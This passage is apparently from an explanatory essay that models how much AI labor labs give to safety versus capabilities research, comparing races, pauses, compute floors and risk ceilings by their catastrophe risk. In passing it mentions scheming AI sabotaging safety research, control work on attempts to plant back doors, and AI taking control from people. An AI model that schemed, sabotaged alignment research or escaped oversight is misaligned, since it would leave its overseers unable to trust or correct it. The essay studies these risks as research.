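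In the two-equation model, by contrast, moving labor from capabilities to safety always helped. The results differ because Gan's model includes state danger. If all the danger came from training new systems, extra time could not add risk in Gan's model either.

### Safety work that also advances capabilities

To model mixed research, Gan supposes that each unit of safety compute also does as much for capabilities as 0.2 units of capabilities compute. This hardly changes the risk of a given split, because the spillover is small compared with the half of the lab's compute that capabilities research already has. With a 14.5% safety share, capabilities advance about 2% faster at each level and the risk rises from 58.1% to 58.7%.

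Spillover from safety work to capabilities matters much more when capabilities get a small share of compute. Under the AI Futures Project's compute floors, safety gets 25% of compute and capabilities get 5%. The project models safety compute as one-fifth as useful for capabilities as compute spent on them directly. The spillover is then worth another 5%, which doubles the compute that effectively goes to capabilities. With a returns exponent of 0.5, capabilities would advance 41% faster than the official split suggests.

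Spillover is also the exception in Gan's model where committing early substantially raises the risk. Faster progress brings customers better services sooner, so more compute can go to safety without exceeding the limit on their losses. A regulator who doesn't know about the spillover doesn't take advantage of this and leaves the risk about 5 points higher than necessary. Without spillover, not knowing how productive safety research is adds at most 0.15 points.

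That second number means only that the regulator would choose almost the same split whether safety research worked well or badly. The risk under that split still ranges from 31% to 97% in the productivity table.

### Several labs in a race

The results so far assume a single lab that follows whatever split the regulator chooses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and choose how much compute to put into capabilities. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab considers only its own losses. Gan sets the strength of the competition so that the labs choose to spend 50% of their compute on capabilities when safety gets 5%.

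Gan then imposes larger safety shares on all three. The last column gives the risk if the labs had kept capabilities at 50%, calculated from the same equations.

| Safety share of all compute | Capabilities share the labs choose | Risk | Risk with capabilities at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 65% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 46% |

As safety improves, racing becomes less dangerous, so the labs race faster. This cancels about a quarter of the benefit of a larger safety share. The model may exaggerate this response because its labs earn no income from customers. At a 25% safety share, they put the rest of their AI labor into capabilities and leave none for customers, which no real company could afford for long.

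One lab can do little by slowing down alone. If it almost stops capabilities research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule makes all three labs nearly stop, the risk falls to 6% with the safety share still at 5%, but takeoff lengthens to 69 months. Gan's rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff, which doesn't include what customers lose from such a long wait.

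If the rule can delay takeoff by at most 12 months, the risk of catastrophe is 47% with a 5% safety share. In the single-lab model, a 25% safety share gives almost the same risk without any delay, as long as the lab takes the compute from customers and doesn't speed up its capabilities research.

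## The starting gap and the time available

In the two-equation model, the starting gap changed the threshold share less than relative returns did, but the model took the gap as given. In practice, the size of the gap depends partly on which kind of research AI speeds up first. Suppose alignment and capabilities have been advancing at the same pace, and AI then makes capabilities research ten times as fast while alignment research stays at the old pace. Each month this continues widens the gap by nine months of progress at the old pace, so six months widens it by four and a half years.

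A larger safety share can't realistically make up for this lag. If the lab in the 20% case faced it, with λ at 0.5, it would have to give safety 96% of its AI labor to keep alignment gaining 1.5 points for each point of capability. That would nearly stop capabilities research.

### Which research speeds up first

The forecast mentioned earlier, that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, is based on ratings of five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. The author rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher number means AI can speed up the work more easily. The ratings combine the author's judgments, made after skimming papers from each area, with ratings by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The averages below are calculated from the published ratings.

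| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress needs labor more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
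| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Agent scaffolding, the software that turns a language model into an agent, has the highest score (7.4), and alignment theory has the lowest (4.0). The scores for capabilities and safety research overlap a little. Research on better algorithms for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, scores 5.4 because it needs so much compute, which puts it below interpretability, control and tests for dangerous capabilities.

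Nearly all of the difference between the two fields comes from feedback. Without that factor, safety would average 5.9 and capabilities 6.0, because safety's smaller need for compute offsets its other disadvantages. The scores only rank the areas, so a difference of 1.2 points could mean a lag of weeks or years, and the author warns that better AI might speed up every area at almost the same time.

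One commenter objected that AI systems may well not be scheming when they start doing this research. The author replied that capabilities would still come first if the sabotage factor were dropped, and the published ratings support this. The commenter's more serious objection was that once AI systems can do week-long tasks, a capabilities researcher may have to wait a week to find out whether a change has improved them. Safety researchers already rely on substitutes for the test they can't safely run, and many of these are quick.

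The commenter exempted pre-training and efficiency research, where results can be measured quickly. If feedback in the other three capabilities areas became as poor as it is in safety, capabilities' lead would halve. It might not shrink at all, because Chen and colleagues expect some alignment faults to appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would slow safety experiments too.

Another commenter pointed out that some research benefits from large amounts of mediocre work. Mediocre ideas for pre-training are nearly useless even in large numbers, but control researchers can learn a lot from thousands of clumsy attempts to plant a back door in a program. The author agreed, but didn't think this changed the overall conclusion.

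A reader of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research suspected that the order can't be changed. Capabilities research can ultimately be judged by revenue or chip production, whereas judgments about alignment depend on people who may be wrong. If so, capabilities research might be easier to automate, however hard safety researchers work on their tools. A more hopeful recommendation, from the scoring exercise, is to turn more safety problems into ones with a measurable score. Labs could also give each new model to safety researchers for a month before using it to improve capabilities, which would shorten the lag directly.

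### Skills that arrive late

Many other sciences need AI systems that can do research with unclear feedback, so companies have a reason to build them whether or not they care about alignment. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this but worries that AI might automate capabilities research well before it automates science in general. By the time AI could do the kinds of research that alignment needs, an intelligence explosion might have used up most of the available time, and the systems might be more likely to scheme. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to grade new work.

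Carlsmith expects any AI that could take control from people to also be able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts. If so, developers would probably have systems capable of this research for some period before a loss of control, provided they could get the systems to do it safely. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and Carlsmith considers running out of time a very serious danger even for a developer with such systems.

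### The minimum time for safety work

Even if AI can do safety research from the first day of takeoff, the research may take a minimum number of months. In a paper on risk ceilings, Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month and that no capability level will arrive more than 12 months late. The hazard ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three labs, close to the 1% that the AI Futures Project gave as an example. The limit on delay is meant to prevent a rival from overtaking the leading lab.

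Without any safety research, the system at the end of takeoff would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use, which is 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge therefore has to cut the hazard 57-fold, or by almost six halvings. At a 5% share of compute, safety research lowers the logarithm of the hazard by 0.086 a month, and a larger share multiplies that rate by the learning speed *y*(*s*). The minimum time is the required reduction divided by the rate:

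$$T_{\min} = \frac{\ln 57}{0.086\,\theta\,y(s)} \approx \frac{47}{\theta\,y(s)}\ \text{months}$$

θ (theta) is the productivity of safety research relative to the fitted value. If all compute goes to safety, *y* is 2.74 and alignment needs at least 17.2 months to catch up. The lab has 30 months, made up of 18 for takeoff at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If θ is below 0.57, alignment can't catch up even if the lab spends all 30 months on safety work alone, so the lab can't keep both promises under any rule.

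Applying the formula to other constant shares shows how far the share can replace time.

| Safety share of all compute | Minimum time at the fitted productivity | Minimum time at half that productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47 months | 94 months |
| 15% | 34 months | 69 months |
| 25% | 29 months | 58 months |
| 33% | 26 months | 52 months |
| 100% | 17 months | 34 months |

The true times would be somewhat longer, because the formula leaves out the danger of training each new system. A lab that gave safety all of its compute would also never build the final system. But the table shows that raising the share from 5% to a third cuts the time by less than half, even though it multiplies safety compute by almost seven.

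The starting gap affects the minimum time less than productivity does. A lab that began takeoff with the equivalent of an extra year of safety work at a 5% share would need 4.4 fewer months with all compute on safety. If the final system were twice as dangerous, the lab would need to halve the hazard one more time, which would take 2.9 months. Halving productivity would double the minimum time, because each halving of the hazard would take twice as long.

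The result depends on Gan's assumption that learning responds to the share of compute rather than the amount. If the part of learning that uses compute also grew with the square root of the lab's total compute, the minimum would fall from 17.2 to about 12.5 months, which is still more than a year.

### Learning first, then replaying development

A lab can get close to the minimum by doing its safety work first. In the plan Gan calls learn-then-replay, the lab stops capabilities research for 12 months and gives all its compute to safety. Its compute quadruples in that year, so 12.5% of the new total equals half of the old one. The lab can then follow its original 18-month schedule exactly, one year late, with 12.5% of its compute on capabilities and 87.5% on safety.

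At the fitted productivity, the first year alone cuts all later hazard about 17-fold. The lab keeps learning almost as fast during the replay, and the risk of catastrophe is 2%, compared with 75% at full speed. The plan keeps both promises as long as productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At that threshold, the risk is 8%. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, Gan's results don't settle whether some other plan could work.

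The safety share still matters after the first year. If the lab went back to a 5% share for the replay and used the rest to serve customers, productivity would have to be at least 1.08 times the fitted value to keep the risk within the ceiling. At the fitted value, the risk would be 9%, which is above the ceiling.

Under the full plan, customers receive nothing for 30 months. They lose all of the two-year value but only 13% of the five-year value, because the lab has far more compute and much better models by the end. If the regulator is confident of the fitted productivity, a version that takes less from customers is enough. The lab learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of its compute to capabilities, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers lose about half of the two-year value and 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk is 8%.

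The low five-year cost is probably optimistic, because Gan assumes that the lab's compute keeps doubling every six months whatever rule it follows. A lab with no customers for 30 months would struggle to pay for that growth. With a 36-month takeoff, the full plan would cost 43% of the five-year value.

The plan also relies on early safety research still working on much stronger systems. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of takeoff, for example because the methods work only on today's models, the plan would fail at the fitted productivity and would need at least 1.07 times that value to succeed.

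### Fixed shares, pauses and risk ceilings

A regulator may prefer a simpler rule. Gan compares several, including these four:

- A *safety floor* moves compute from customers to safety until safety has 25%. Capabilities research keeps its 50%, so nothing arrives late.
- *Compute floors* also give safety 25%, but cut capabilities to 7.7% and leave the rest for customers. Takeoff then lasts 30 months instead of 18.
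- A *pause with safety* stops capabilities research for 12 months early in takeoff and gives its compute to safety.
- A *risk ceiling* makes the lab slow down just enough to keep the hazard at 0.0492 a month, and moves the freed compute to safety.

The table shows the risk of catastrophe under each rule. In each row, Gan adjusts how dangerous the systems are so that the risk at full speed is 75%.

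| Safety productivity | Safety floor | Compute floors | Pause with safety | Risk ceiling | Delay under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the fitted value | 68% | 60% | 54% | 95% | 52 months |
| Half | 60% | 40% | 40% | 82% | 25 months |
| Fitted value | 46% | 16% | 20% | 65% | 12 months |

Two rules give safety 25% of compute, but at the fitted productivity the risk is 16% under the compute floors and 46% under the safety floor. The year of delay accounts for the difference. The delay helps much less when safety research is weak, because the research then produces little knowledge in the extra months.

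Fixed shares and pauses have predictable dates however productive safety research is, but their risk is unpredictable. The ceiling limits the monthly hazard and lets the delay grow. It does badly here because it does not limit the total risk. When safety research is weak, the lab spends years just below the ceiling, and a low hazard over many months can add up to more than a high hazard over a few. Even 30 months at the ceiling would mean a 77% risk.

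These results don't show that ceilings are a bad idea, since learn-then-replay obeys the same ceiling with a risk of 2%. Much of the problem comes from waiting to slow down until the hazard reaches the limit. The result at half productivity also depends on the adjustment to 75%. If the systems are as dangerous as in the original scenario, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88%, with a 33-month delay.

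The AI Futures Project, which proposed the compute floors, objects that a constant limit on capabilities compute adds most of its extra time while systems are still fairly weak, whereas the group wants that time late in takeoff. The same thing happens in Gan's equations, where about 11 of the 12 months that the floors add come before capabilities are halfway up the scale. The floors still do well in the model because knowledge gained early protects every later system.

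### Arguments against delay

The most common objection to pausing is that a rival will catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. A US pause could therefore gain roughly a year. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this kind of delay "burning a lead", and it lasts only as long as the lead does. A developer can also drop out of the race and publish safety research, but it can't stop the others from building dangerous systems.

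The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Slowing down would also leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to copy or steal, and might give US companies time to improve their security. China might even slow down too, since it has its own reasons to fear a loss of control.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, argues that mutual restraint may be easier than people assume. Suppose a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the country has a reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and few gains would justify that. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing whatever the other does, because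 here both sides would keep holding back if each expected the other to. The argument fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, and Carlsmith grants that this could happen.

International restraint has other drawbacks. Carlsmith worries most about agreements that concentrate power over AI in a few hands and about giving ground to authoritarian governments. A long pause can also create an *overhang*, in which unused compute or ideas pile up and lead to very fast progress once the pause ends.

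Delay also prolongs exposure to existing systems. In Gan's scenario, a month's pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk by about three percentage points, even if safety keeps its usual 5% share of AI labor. A later pause helps less because existing systems are more dangerous by then and less of the hazard is still to come. After about month 16, pausing at that share raises the risk.

If safety research produced nothing, the compute floors would raise the risk by 5.4 points, because the lab would spend longer with every system. An early 12-month pause would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the lab's compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab later passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that starts after month 12.8 would raise the risk. Gan assumes that training a new system faster is no more dangerous. If faster training is more dangerous, the rapid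 catch-up after a pause could cancel the benefit, which is the worry about an overhang.

### What racing does to safety labor

A race leaves less time at each capability level, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that it also reduces the share of labor given to safety. Companies under pressure from rivals put more of their people and AI labor into capabilities and into defending against those rivals. Racing is therefore a bet that alignment needs little labor, although nobody knows how much it needs. It also makes some safety research less useful, because a test showing that a system is dangerous helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

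In Gan's model, a race that halved a 5% safety share would slow safety learning by 15%. A race that made takeoff twice as fast would halve the safety knowledge the lab had at the end. Together, the two changes would reduce that knowledge by 57%, mostly because the lab would have less time.

Supporters of racing can reply that alignment research depends on progress at the frontier. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that more capable systems are better subjects for safety experiments and may do better safety research themselves, so a pause while systems are weak might give researchers months they can't use well. This is a reason to reach useful systems reasonably soon, but not to race past them, because a developer benefits from Carlsmith's "sweet spot" only if it can stay there for a while.

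### A year of delay as a safety share

In the two-equation model, a pause in capabilities research can roughly substitute for a higher safety share. With λ at 0.5 and ρ at 3, a lab with a 6% safety share ended up with alignment 30 points behind at the danger level. Raising the share to 20% would close that gap. At the pace of the earlier example, the lab could instead stop capabilities research for nine months while its safety work continued with the same labor. The pause could be much shorter, a little over two months, if the lab moved the idle capabilities labor to safety work.

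In Gan's scenario, it takes a larger safety share to make up for lost time. The 12-month pause used to fit productivity lowers the risk to 40% with safety's share at 5%. By Gan's equations, a constant share of about 32% of all compute, or 39% of research compute, would achieve the same risk without a delay if the extra compute came from serving customers.

Most of the danger arrives around month 16 or later. Safety research produces knowledge about 76% faster with a 32% share of AI labor than with 5%, so by month 16 the larger share has added roughly 12 months' worth of knowledge, the same amount as a year's pause. The length of pause that matches the larger share therefore depends little on how productive safety research is, but heavily on how learning responds to compute.

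| Learning that needs no dedicated compute | Returns to the rest | Safety share of all compute equal to a year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Proportional | 13% |
| None | Square root | 16% |
| Half | Square root | 32% |
| Half | Fourth root | No share is enough |
| Nine-tenths | Square root | No share is enough |

The length of takeoff matters just as much. If takeoff lasted 36 months, a larger share would have twice as long to take effect, and giving safety about 15% of compute would match a year of delay under Gan's square-root rule. If takeoff lasted six months, no share could match a year of delay, because even a lab that gave safety all its compute would gain less than 11 extra months' worth of knowledge.
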